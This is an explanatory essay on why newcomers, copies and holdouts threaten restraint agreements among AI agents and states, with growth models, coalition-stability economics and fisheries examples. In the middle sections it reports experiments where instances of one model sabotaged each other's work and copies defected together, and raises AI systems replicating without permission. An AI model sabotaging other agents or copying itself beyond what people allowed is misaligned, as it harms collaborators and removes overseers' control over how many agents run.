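# Newly created agents, copies and non-signatories as a threat to restraint agreements

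## What a restraint agreement is and how agents come to be outside it

A restraint agreement is a pact in which each member gives up something that would make it more competitive, on condition that the others give it up too. The members sign because all of them lose if everyone takes the advantage. States have long made such agreements about arsenals and fish stocks, and writers on advanced AI and the long-term future ask whether artificial agents could agree to limit their growth or copying. But new agents keep appearing after the signing, and they are not among the members.

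Suppose ten software agents share a data centre with a fixed supply of computing power. Each can spend its share on whatever it cares about or on getting a bigger share, by outbidding the others for machines or undercutting them for paid work. An agent gains if it alone competes for a bigger share. If all ten do, each still has about a tenth of the machines but little left for anything else. So the ten agree to cap each agent at its present size. A year later, the fourth agent has made three copies of itself, and a programmer who had no part in the agreement has built another agent. One more agent, which existed all along, declined to sign and still uses the same machines. There are now fifteen agents, and only ten have agreed to the cap.

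Agents that have no restraint agreement can crowd a shared resource. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A cap on requests would very probably have left nearly all the agents better off. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

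### Why agents would want restraint

Agents win competitions through power, which is different from the things they value. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) starts from the worry that if agents can always improve their odds by trading something good for more power, enough competition will gradually eliminate the good things. Carlsmith's list of what might be lost includes consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. In such a world, agents would lose consciousness once it turned out that the work could be done without it.

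The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had described two versions of this long before, both involving uploads (human minds that run on computers). In one version, uploads outsource their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their deciding to specialised modules. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted, until a rich and intricate economy may contain nobody who is conscious. In the other version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. The paper uses these scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good by default. It does not predict either outcome, which would be a stronger claim and much harder to defend.

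Agents with richer lives could lose this competition by running out of resources and dying out, or by keeping everything they have while their share of the total shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because the competitors use up space and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile.

Bostrom is sceptical that play and art would be useful enough to justify the resources they take. Animals and people use many wasteful displays to advertise their fitness, such as the peacock's tail. But much of this display serves sexual selection, which has no role among agents that reproduce by copying, and an auditor who can inspect an agent directly can verify its quality with fewer resources than a display requires.

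Carlsmith discusses a more serious reason for optimism, the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, an agent with good values can do whatever its rivals do to gain resources, and differ from them only in how it uses those resources. If that is right, good values are not inherently a competitive disadvantage. But competition can still produce what Carlsmith calls negative-sum dynamics, in which every participant ends up worse off than under some available alternative. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and rival settlers of space might use up much of what they were racing for in order to arrive sooner. The classic remedy for such dynamics is coordination.

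A restraint agreement is a remedy of that kind, and it depends on the parties caring about the waste. Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust loses nothing by racing, so it has no reason to sign. Nobody knows how common such agents would be, but even a few could make a pact fail that works for everyone who dislikes waste.

### Signatories, holdouts, newcomers and copies

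In the data centre, the ten agents that accepted the agreement are its *signatories*. An *outsider* is any agent that the agreement does not bind. The twelfth agent is a *holdout* because it existed at signing and refused to join. The eleventh is a *newcomer* because it came into existence after signing. The fourth agent's three duplicates are both newcomers and *copies*, a term that covers exact and altered duplicates. A *lineage* is an agent, its copies, and any agents that it or they create. If the fourth agent had built the eleventh, the eleventh would belong to the fourth agent's lineage without being a copy.

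These terms partly overlap. A newcomer that signs is no longer an outsider but is still a newcomer, and the older members may know very little about it. A signatory that withdraws under the pact's rules becomes an outsider, though it is neither a holdout nor a newcomer.

Holdouts and newcomers need separate terms because an agreement can control one group and still be undermined by the other. Bostrom asks whether a society could stop ruthless competitors from arising at all. Uploads could catch copying errors by checking several times that a copy matches the original before running it. It is much harder to foresee what an agent will become through learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules. Even perfect control over new agents would fail if the starting population contained some that wanted to multiply without limit. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that at least some people alive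 today would copy themselves many times if they could.

Computer scientists study a milder form of the newcomer problem, which they call "agent openness", when agents enter or leave a system while it is running. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) note in *PLATO* that the usual methods for training groups of agents assume a fixed set of agents and tasks. Their test case is a simulated fire crew whose members leave when they run out of suppressant. The crew members all want the fire out, but the eleventh agent in the data centre may want something quite different from what the ten want, so better teamwork methods would not solve the problem. The same researchers use "frame openness" for changes in an agent's own goals, preferences or abilities. Signatories can change in this way too, so an agent may have different goals a year after it signs.

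### Outsiders and cheats

The eleventh and twelfth agents have broken no promise, unlike a signatory that secretly doubles its size. International fisheries policy makes the same distinction, which the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) explains in *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing*. The definitions come from a plan of action that FAO's Committee on Fisheries approved by consensus on 2 March 2001. "Illegal" fishing includes cases where a vessel's flag state belongs to a regional fisheries body and the vessel breaks rules that bind that state. "Unregulated" fishing includes cases where a vessel from a non-member state, or from no state, fishes in the body's area in a way that conflicts with its rules.

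Both kinds of fishing remove fish from the stock, which is presumably why one acronym, IUU (illegal, unreported and unregulated), covers them. FAO notes that IUU fishing puts responsible fishers at a disadvantage and can defeat attempts to rebuild a vulnerable stock.

Members have different options against cheats and outsiders. A cheat accepted the rule, so the other members can apply whatever penalty the agreement provides, though detecting the cheating is hard. An outsider can grow openly, but it never accepted the cap, so members need some other ground for acting against it or some way to make restraint benefit it. Closer monitoring helps against cheating but does little about outsiders beyond showing how many there are.

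Not every outsider is a threat. The twelfth agent, for example, may have no wish to grow. Within a regional body's area, FAO classes fishing by a non-member state's vessel as "unregulated" only when it conflicts with the body's measures, so a vessel that happens to keep to the quota does not count. Bostrom similarly expects many agents of the competitive type to be harmless or even useful to the others, and sees a danger only in those that would reduce the total room available to agents with richer lives.

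Whether the fourth agent violates the pact depends on a few words of drafting. If the pact forbids any agent to exceed its present size, the fourth agent and its three copies all comply, even though together they use four times what the fourth agent used before. If the pact caps the total size of each lineage, the fourth agent violates it.

Fishing states have less of this trouble because the rules apply to a ship through the state whose flag it flies. When a member state registers a new trawler, the rules cover it from its first day at sea. Software agents have no equivalent of a flag unless someone creates one. Whether the fourth agent's promise could serve that purpose, and bind its copies too, is a harder question than how to word the agreement.

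### Why software agents make the problem sharper

Human newcomers arrive slowly. Bostrom notes that a couple can have at most about one child a year, and that the child needs about a decade and a half before it can have children. A community bound by a pact can therefore anticipate the next generation and has years to teach it the rules. New states appear even less often. An upload or an AI, by contrast, could reproduce almost instantly, and the copy would need no upbringing because it would start with everything the original knew. Bostrom suggests that such a population could double in days or less. Even if it doubled only once a week, a single agent would become 1,024 in ten weeks.

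Developers also have a financial reason to copy agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that because software is easy to duplicate, developers can spread the vast expense of training a system over millions of instances. Once the system is trained, the main cost of each additional agent is the computing power to run it.

That cost is still a limit. Bostrom expects that, without social limits on reproduction, scarce resources would drive average income down until frequent copying became impossible. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a small version of this limit at Anthropic. A single shared machine could hold only about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Once each agent had its own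 small virtual machine, 1,000 agents running the same Claude model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first version of that proof, published in September 2026, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Researchers have also set around 950 AI agents to search one DNA database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026).

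One company started these agents and set their tasks, and they were not competing with anyone, so they are evidence only of how many agents can be created. With enough machines, a pact of ten could face a thousand outsiders within days. People decided how many agents to run in these projects, but an AI system that could replicate without permission would remove even that check.

Copies are also easy to alter. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context, meaning the instructions and information they have to work with. In one of the company's experiments, three instances of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work, although 98%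 of the runs with the Mythos 5 model ended in a truce. The three instances differed only in their assignments. Someone could therefore turn a copy of a signatory against the agreement by giving it new orders, without retraining it.

Unaltered copies pose a different problem because they tend to act alike. When 30 agents built on one model came online at the same time in another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of them gave a piece of their work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray, the agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment. People usually abandon a pact a few at a time, which gives the rest a chance to respond, but identical copies might all leave at once. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and will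 not all be Claude models, so the laboratory result probably overstates the danger.

A year after signing, the ten agents in the data centre have three questions to answer. The first is how much the outsiders stand to gain, which depends on how much faster they grow than agents that keep to the cap. The second is whether the ten can bind the outsiders, given that the twelfth agent refused, nobody asked the eleventh, and the three copies may or may not have inherited a promise. If they cannot, the third is whether they must control the creation of agents. Bostrom thinks that such control would not be enough by itself, and that only a singleton could keep this kind of competition in check. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

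## How fast an unrestrained outsider gains ground

Let x be the outsiders' share of all resources, so that the signatories hold 1 − x. The odds of outsiders to signatories are then x/(1 − x): outsiders with a tenth of everything stand at one to nine. If the outsiders' holdings grow at one steady rate and the signatories' at a lower one, the ratio between them grows at the difference. That difference is the selective advantage, s, and after a time t

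x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) × e^(st)

where x₀ is the outsiders' share at the start and e is about 2.718. Outsiders growing at 3% a year against signatories at 2% gain exactly as fast as outsiders growing at 1% against signatories that stand still.

Outsiders that begin with one part in a million reach parity, meaning half of everything, once e^(st) has grown to a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes 13.8/s, or about 1,380 years if s is 1% a year and 14 years if it is 100% a year. These rates compound continuously, so 100% a year multiplies the odds by 2.7 each year rather than two. If the outsiders double every day relative to the signatories, parity takes 20 days, because twenty doublings make slightly more than a million.

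| Outsiders' advantage | From a millionth to 1% | To 50% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 920 years | 1,380 years | 1,840 years |
| 100% a year | 9 years | 14 years | 18 years |
| Doubling daily | 13 days | 20 days | 27 days |

The outsiders are below 1% for two thirds of the time they take to reach parity, and a signatory that watched only the totals might see nothing to worry about during that period. Starting numbers matter surprisingly little. Starting with a tenth as many outsiders delays parity by 2.3/s, which is 230 years at an advantage of 1% a year but just over three days if the outsiders double daily. If the twelfth agent in the data centre were the only outsider and faced ten signatories of its own size, daily doubling would bring it to parity with them in those same three days or so.

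The pact may not last even that long. Bostrom points out that powers that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on the things they value before anyone overtakes them. Members could abandon a pact while the outsiders are still negligibly small, as soon as they calculate that the outsiders will overtake them and believe the result.

### When new outsiders keep arriving

The formula leaves out newcomers. Suppose that each year a fraction m of the signatories' resources passes to new outsiders, because members withdraw or because someone turns members' copies to other purposes. Suppose also that enforcement works, so that the outsiders' holdings shrink relative to the signatories' at a rate d. The share then changes as follows:

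rate of change of x = (1 − x) × (m − d·x)

This is zero when x = m/d. With m at 0.1% a year and d at 10% a year, the outsiders' share settles at 1%. They then lose a tenth of that share each year, which equals the 0.1% that arrives. Starting from no outsiders, the share gets halfway there in about seven years. Population geneticists use the same balance to explain why a harmful gene can linger at a low frequency, since mutation recreates it about as fast as selection removes it.

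The balance exists only while d exceeds m. If outsiders arrive faster than enforcement wears them down, they end up with everything.

If enforcement fails and outsiders grow 1% a year faster than signatories while the same 0.1% trickle continues, outsiders starting from zero will hold half of all resources after about 225 years. Stopping the trickle would save the pact only if there were no outsiders already, since a single holdout with a millionth of the resources would still reach parity in 1,380 years. Which side grows faster therefore matters more than whether outsiders ever arise. Signatories can tolerate a modest supply of new outsiders if they outgrow them, but if they grow more slowly, preventing most new outsiders only delays the outsiders' rise.

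Bostrom thinks that if agents with richer lives occasionally turn into single-minded competitors, or have offspring that do, at least as many competitors must convert in the other direction. That is true in the unregulated market he describes, where nothing else holds the competitors back, but with enforcement no converts are necessary.

The calculation assumes that an outsider is dangerous in proportion to what it owns. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises vacuum decay as a possible exception. This is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. If an agent with very few resources could set it off, a steady 1% of outsiders would be far too many, and preventing the wrong agent from ever arising would matter more than how fast outsiders grow.

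### Hardin's argument that restraint eliminates itself

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) used this kind of selection to argue against appealing to people's consciences to have fewer children. Those who ignore the appeal have more children than those who heed it. If children take after their parents, the fraction of people with the conscience to heed the appeal shrinks with each generation.

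Hardin took the idea from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who acknowledged that the process might take hundreds of generations. That would imply a fairly small advantage. If large families needed 300 generations to grow from a millionth of the population to half, their advantage would be just under 5% per generation.

The argument works only if children tend to take on their parents' attitude. Hardin thought it made no difference whether parents passed it on through genes or upbringing, and as far as the arithmetic goes, he was right. But if the children of large families choose small families as often as everyone else does, large families will not become more common.

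Recent history seems to favour this objection. Fertility has fallen dramatically in rich countries, which could hardly have happened if people simply repeated their parents' choices. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom accepts the decline but argues that people's instincts about children evolved under different conditions and have not yet adapted to contraception. If conditions stayed the same for enough generations, he argues, people would evolve an aversion to contraceptives or a strong desire for large families, and cultural change might have the same effect sooner.

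Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has kept growing even though many members leave. A couple needs two children to replace itself, so if seven of the nine left, the sect would still maintain its numbers, leaving aside early deaths. The argument therefore holds even if most children leave, provided the difference in birth rates is big enough. I would not conclude much more than that from one small sect, and the argument doesn't require it.

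Another reply is that Hardin was attacking restraint that rests on conscience alone, where nothing happens to people who ignore the appeal. He recommended coercion that the people affected had agreed to, and a restraint agreement with penalties is close to that. But his argument still applies to any outsider the penalties cannot reach.

The assumption about inheritance is much safer for software agents than it was for people. An agent that wants to multiply produces copies that want the same. Exact copying also preserves restraint, so a signatory's copies will be equally restrained unless someone alters them or experience changes them. Accurate copying therefore keeps m low, but it also lets any existing advantage compound without loss.

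### Losing resources and losing share

Neither the formula nor Hardin's argument shows whether the signatories end up poorer. Bostrom separates two senses of being outcompeted: losing what one has and holding a shrinking share. In a data centre with a fixed number of machines, the two are the same, because every machine an outsider gains is one that somebody else loses.

When total resources grow, signatories can get richer even as their share shrinks. Suppose outsiders start with 10% of all resources and grow at 3% a year, while signatories grow at 2%. After a century the outsiders hold 23%, and the signatories are more than seven times richer than when they signed. Signatories that wanted only a comfortable life have lost nothing, but those that care how the rest of the world's resources are used have lost a good deal and will keep losing.

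Even those signatories could come out ahead if the competitors added more to the total than they took. Bostrom thinks robots that own property but have no feelings could in theory do this.

A shrinking share of wealth probably won't stay harmless forever, because wealth buys the means of taking more. Bostrom imagines powerful competitors robbing the others openly, or more quietly by getting governments to pass laws that favour the powerful. Each side could steal from the other, but the less productive side would probably lose more than it gained.

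An open war for resources might nevertheless leave some of the less efficient agents alive. Bostrom does not expect the more and less efficient types to fight on opposite sides. Coalitions would bargain for unattached agents, and if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently and verifiably, those that had joined the winning coalition would be safe afterwards. Reaching safety this way would still involve a destructive war, and the argument assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

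### The race for unclaimed resources

Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owns. As far as anyone knows, most of the universe has no owner. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled what happens when settlers race for it.

In the model, "seeds" fly between "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands founds a colony, which gathers resources for a time and then spends them on launching more seeds, many of which perish on the way. The number that arrive safely is

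G = R/(C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend after building its launch site, C is the cost of launching one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. A colony that waits longer has a larger R. A colony that leaves early gets ahead.

Suppose colonies at the front of the expansion regularly had a G above one, so that each founded more than one successor. Some of them could then leave a little earlier, or send their seeds a little further, and still increase in number. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until the front moves at the highest speed at which each colony just replaces itself, with G equal to one. Growth at the oases and death between them are both enormous, and on average one seed from each oasis founds another colony.

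In Hanson's model, settlers may begin with all sorts of preferences, but after a long enough time the ones at the front will be those that behaved as if speed were everything, even if nobody wanted that outcome. They will also have put a lot of resources into tougher seeds. Hanson estimates that a trillion plain seeds do as well at the front as a million that penetrate twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate four times as well. Colonists left behind would mostly be hurrying to catch up, and the regions they had crossed could still contain vast unused resources.

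Those who hold back lose ground more abruptly in this race than during growth inside a data centre. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter*, another of his essays, that colonists become outnumbered if they travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate. Members of a restraint agreement would probably have to do some or all of these. Policing the front would also be difficult. In an email exchange with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson considered "sooners", a name that recalls the settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the land was officially open. Colonists without property rights already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch a sooner rise roughly exponentially with its lead.

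Hanson says his model assumes that nobody enforces rights to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it; that colonies vary in their values and are free to act on them; and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to shape the front. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the last of these. In Hanson's model the hops are short, so selection has many generations to work on. If probes crossed very long distances in one flight, there would be few generations and much less selection. The paper adds that its own long-range scheme was not designed for speed, so competition among the settlers might still change their behaviour.

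Distance also limits the race. Because the universe is expanding, sufficiently remote galaxies are permanently out of reach, so a small difference in speed has limited time to matter. Over a journey of ten billion light-years, a settler slowed by one part in a million would fall behind by 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. Instructions to stop racing and live well at the end should weigh very little, so settlers with good values could fly almost as fast as anyone. Carlsmith worries that locusts might do something these settlers would refuse to do, such as burning an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which would give them a large lead over billions of light-years.

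A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a country far behind the leading economy could overtake it by being first to build a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun. The current ratio of outsiders to signatories would then be a poor guide to the future ratio, because nearly all the resources involved are still unclaimed.

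These outcomes depend on more than physics. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the mix of reckless and careful settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, with selection determining the mix where coordination is weak.

### Whether restraint costs growth

So far s has been positive for any outsider beyond the reach of enforcement. A cap on copying presumably slows its members' growth somewhat, and outsiders may gain in other ways. Carlsmith suggests that some agents might not care whether their successors share their values, and so put no resources into ensuring it, while others might gain by being less cautious. But Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. One agent's advantage over another depends on the setting (a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land), and signatories have some influence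 over the setting.

Limited resources are one factor in how fast an outsider gains ground. An outsider that started with one machine in a million and doubled its holdings every day would need half a million machines within three weeks. If all the machines have owners, its growth depends on how well it can buy, rent or steal them, however quickly it can copy itself. The world economy grew by about 3% a year in the three decades before Bostrom wrote *The Future of Humanity*, and an economy growing at that rate adds capacity slowly. Daily doubling is therefore plausible while there are idle machines, but not for long after they run out. This limit does not make the signatories safe, because an outsider that earns more from each machine than they do can keep outbidding them even when no machines are idle.

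Stealing is harder under defence dominance, meaning that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Distance is the main reason to expect it in space. An attacker has to carry its weapons across light-years, while a defender that arrived first can build with what is around it. Beren Millidge argues for this view in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2026), but warns that he is not a physicist.

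An unsigned review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to the physics. The worst error it reports is in a figure for how far a beam of light spreads, which is off by ten orders of magnitude. Another objection is to a proposal to shelter habitats in the shadow of a giant black hole, whose gravity would bend light towards them. According to the review, the main conclusion may still hold.

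Attackers may also do well, because very large structures would be slow to dodge and a fast projectile arrives soon after the light that reveals it. If a projectile moved at nine-tenths of the speed of light, a target that saw it a light-hour away would have less than seven minutes before impact. Carlsmith reports often meeting people who are confident that defence wins in space, and is clearly surprised by their confidence.

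In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt puts the chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects at perhaps 80%, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The 20% loss seems to come from multiplying the remaining 20% chance by the loss of nearly everything. Greenblatt calls the dynamics obviously unclear and would want serious safeguards while the answer is uncertain.

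Even if the 80% is right, the 20% may be too low for a restraint agreement. Easy defence protects whoever arrives first, outsider or signatory. If signatories have promised to expand slowly, outsiders can take the empty territory and then hold it easily. Greenblatt's expected loss makes most sense for settlers that race about as fast as the locusts and slow down later. In the same comment, Greenblatt warns that a race to launch probes could disadvantage agents that want to reflect before launching.

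Signatories can also reverse s by reserving benefits for members. Suppose the cap costs each member 5% a year in growth. Members trade only with one another, and such trade would add 7% a year to the growth of an agent that could deal with everybody. Outsiders trade among themselves on the same terms. If the gain from trade is proportional to the size of each side, the outsiders' advantage is

s = 5% − 7% × (1 − 2x)

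When outsiders are rare, they have almost nobody to trade with, and they grow 2% a year more slowly than signatories. This disadvantage disappears when they hold one seventh of all resources. Above that, they grow faster than signatories, and the gap widens as their share increases.

These figures are invented, but any benefit that depends on the size of the membership tends to produce a threshold like this. Such a benefit also makes newcomers more dangerous than they were under steady enforcement. The signatories' faster growth can offset an inflow of at most 0.07% a year. In the earlier example, an inflow of 0.1% left the outsiders with a harmless 1% share, but here it would push them past the threshold and eventually to 100%. While outsiders are still few, each would grow faster by signing, so a holdout that cares about growth must have some other reason to refuse.

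## Why agents that could join stay out

An agent may still refuse to sign after watching ten others in its data centre keep to their cap for a year. It may prefer universal restraint to a universal race, but it does better still if the ten hold back and it does not. Economists call such an agent a free rider. Or it may want growth for its own sake, so that universal restraint doesn't appeal to it.

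In a talk, Carlsmith treats free riders and locusts as separate problems. Free riders all want their contest to end, so they have something to bargain about. Locusts want only to grow and would rather the contest continued. Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with a leopard, which will not behave any better in return.

Locusts also break the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, can copy every move of a rival AI that wants only paperclips until the end, when they use their resources for different goals. A locust has no use for resources at the end, so it can burn everything it captures to go faster. The utilitarian can copy that only by destroying the resources it was competing for.

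Carlsmith also lists less extreme failures. An agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a rival that does both, and an agent that has to protect fragile biological humans has a weak point that its rivals lack. Carlsmith concedes that choosing the rival's values to make the assumption fail is a little unfair, since real competition may never produce a pure locust. But agents that come to value growth for its own sake probably compete slightly better, so Carlsmith expects pressure in that direction. Many outsiders might then be partly locusts, and the other agents could still get them to hold back but would have to give up a lot in return.

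A restraint agreement weakens strategy-stealing by design, because signatories have promised not to copy outsiders who gain by racing. They could reserve the right to race whenever an outsider does. A paperclip-maker would take that threat seriously because a race would leave it with fewer paperclips, but a locust would race anyway.

### How many free riders a pact can hold

If nobody can force members to stay, a pact lasts only while staying suits them. Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, use a test that economists first devised for cartels. A pact is stable if no member would gain by leaving it (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining it (external stability).

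Very few pacts pass this test in the simplest model, a version of which appears in Harstad (2024), *On International Cooperation*. The model has n identical agents. Each unit of restraint, whoever provides it, adds b to every agent's payoff. Providing q units also subtracts cq²/2 from the provider's payoff, so each further unit subtracts more than the one before. An outsider considers only its own benefit and stops at q = b/c, because beyond that point another unit would subtract more than b. Each member of a coalition of k agents considers the benefit to all k, so it provides q = kb/c.

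Now let one member leave. It cuts its own restraint from k to 1, counting in units of b/c. The other k − 1 members have one agent fewer to consider, so each of them cuts back by 1. In units of b²/c, the leaver's gains and losses are:

benefit lost = (k − 1) + (k − 1) = 2(k − 1)

cost saved = (k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)(k + 1)/2

Staying is worthwhile only if a member would save no more by leaving than it would lose. That requires (k + 1)/2 ≤ 2, so k can be at most 3. When k is 3, a member is indifferent between staying and leaving, and is usually assumed to stay.

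With ten agents, the payoffs in the same units are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

If all ten agents joined a pact, each would be more than five times as well off as with no pact, but any one of them could then get 81.5 by leaving. The pact ends up with three members, who get 11.5 each, while the seven agents that stay out get 15.5 each. By this reasoning, the data centre's original pact should have started losing members on its first day.

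This result doesn't depend on b, c or n. If newcomers raise the population from ten to fifteen, the stable coalition still has three members, and its coverage falls from 30% to 20%. With a thousand agents, it covers 0.3%. Universal restraint would then be worth 500,000 to each agent, but the three-member pact still leaves each member only 2 units better off than no pact would. Newcomers in this model leave the pact intact but make it irrelevant, even though they are relatively mild outsiders who each still restrain themselves by one unit out of self-interest.

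### What allows larger coalitions

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly gloomy conclusion from two different models, one of them an indefinitely repeated game. In both, a self-enforcing agreement can do little better than no agreement when many countries share a resource.

In Osmani and Tol's example of Barrett's approach, the members choose their restraint first and the outsiders then respond. Five of the ten countries sign. Their pact achieves about a fifth of the gain from full cooperation, but even the full gain would raise the countries' total payoff by less than 2%. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, find more generally that when cutting pollution is cheap, a coalition that moves first can be very large, but its members would have made nearly the same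 cuts without it.

The stable number need not be three. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem, and is below three for some problems and at least 200 for others. Suppose an agent that restrains itself loses 3.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every agent, including itself. Three agents would lose by restraining themselves together, but four would gain 0.5 each. A pact of four therefore holds, because if one left, the other three would give up as well. If restraint instead loses each agent 199.5, a pact of 200 holds for the same reason, and each member again gains only 0.5. Barrett's general result is that about 200 countries can sustain worldwide cooperation only when the gains from it are small.

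Actual treaties often have many more than three members. Only 37 countries committed to cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada later withdrew, but nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement. One explanation Harstad discusses is that modest terms attract more members. In the ten-agent model, if members go only two ninths of the way from what an outsider would do to what would be best for them jointly, all ten can stay in, each restraining itself by three units instead of ten. Each then gets 25.5, which is about half of what full restraint would bring but more than twice what members of the three-agent pact get. If the terms loosen as membership grows, the pact can take in any number of newcomers, provided they are free riders.

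Foresight can also help keep agents in a pact. An agent that leaves the pact of ten for 81.5 assumes that the other nine will stay, although each has just as much reason to leave. Osmani and Tol cite work by Ecchia and Mariotti in which larger coalitions become more likely when countries anticipate such reactions. Among the ten agents, foresight supports a pact of eight, because if one member left, others would follow until five remained, and the first to leave would end up with 29.5 instead of 34. A pact of ten would still lose members, because departures would stop once eight remained and the first to leave would get 65.5.

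Members can also discourage free riding through the length of the pact. In a model by Battaglini and Harstad, countries invest in technology that makes restraint cheaper. They invest little when new negotiations are near, because the others will press whoever has already invested to accept a tighter limit. If one country stays out, the rest sign a short pact while they wait for it, and investment drops, which hurts the free rider as well as the members. The number of members that the threat of a short pact can keep in depends heavily on the cost of technology. If countries value next period's gains at 90% of this period's, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members when investing in clean energy costs as much as going without energy, but only four when it costs twice as much. The threat also works only if the missing country will probably join next time.

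### Open membership and admission by consent

The discussion so far has assumed open membership, under which an agent may join on the same terms as everyone else without asking the members. Yi's *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997) compares this rule with one under which a coalition forms only if everyone in it agrees, and another under which coalitions can break up into smaller ones but cannot admit new members.

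Even when too few agents want to join a pact, requiring members' consent to admit new ones matters if there is more than one pact. Suppose the ten agents had split into a pact of six and a pact of four. Members of the larger pact restrain themselves more and get 34 each, while members of the smaller one get 44. An agent that moved from the six to the four would raise its own payoff to 37.5 and lower its new partners' payoffs to the same figure. They would want to refuse it, but open membership doesn't let them. No admission rule, however, can stop the agent from leaving the six and joining no pact, which would give it 41.5.

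Finus and Rundshagen (2009) compared six sets of membership rules for problems in which outsiders benefit from other agents' cooperation, in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*. Agreements were easier to sustain when members could exclude applicants, and easier still when more agents had to consent. Yi and Shin studied companies that pool their research in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*. Exclusive membership led to more concentrated coalitions than open membership did, but under both rules free riding meant that a coalition of all the companies was rarely stable.

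When a pact admits new agents only with its members' consent, any agent they reject stays outside, which is a drawback if the pact expects newcomers. Open membership guarantees newcomers a place, but that guarantee can weaken the pact before any of them exist.

### The new member problem in fisheries

Some fish stocks move between a country's coastal waters and the high seas, where any state may send boats. States manage these stocks through regional organisations. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 requires an organisation's founders to accommodate later entrants with a "real interest" in the fishery. According to FAO's *The conservation and management of highly migratory and straddling fish stocks*, that phrase is too vague to settle who qualifies.

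FAO uses an example to explain the resulting difficulty, which Kaitala and Munro analysed in 1997. Coastal state V and three distant fishing states, W, X and Y, give up part of their catch for seven years to rebuild a depleted stock. In the eighth year, state Z arrives, accepts all the rules and asks for an equal share of the fish. Z is a free rider even though it follows the rules, because it gave up no catch to rebuild the stock.

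Suppose that rebuilding a stock costs each of four founders 70 and the restored stock is worth 400. If the founders split it equally, each gets 100 and makes a profit of 30. Sharing it with one entrant reduces that profit to 10, and sharing it with two turns it into a loss of just over 3. Founders that expect two entrants will not rebuild the stock, even if neither ever arrives.

Agents that can copy themselves would make this much worse. If the ten in the data centre saved spare capacity and promised every future member an equal share, each would have a reason to create more members by copying itself.

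Fisheries bodies have mostly given latecomers very little. In 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) warned prospective members that its stocks were fully allocated, and that new members could expect access mainly to new fisheries and to a leftover category of quota called "Others". Its counterpart in the north-east Atlantic adopted a similar policy. These policies protect what the founders have invested, but they give other states less reason to join and more reason to fish outside the rules.

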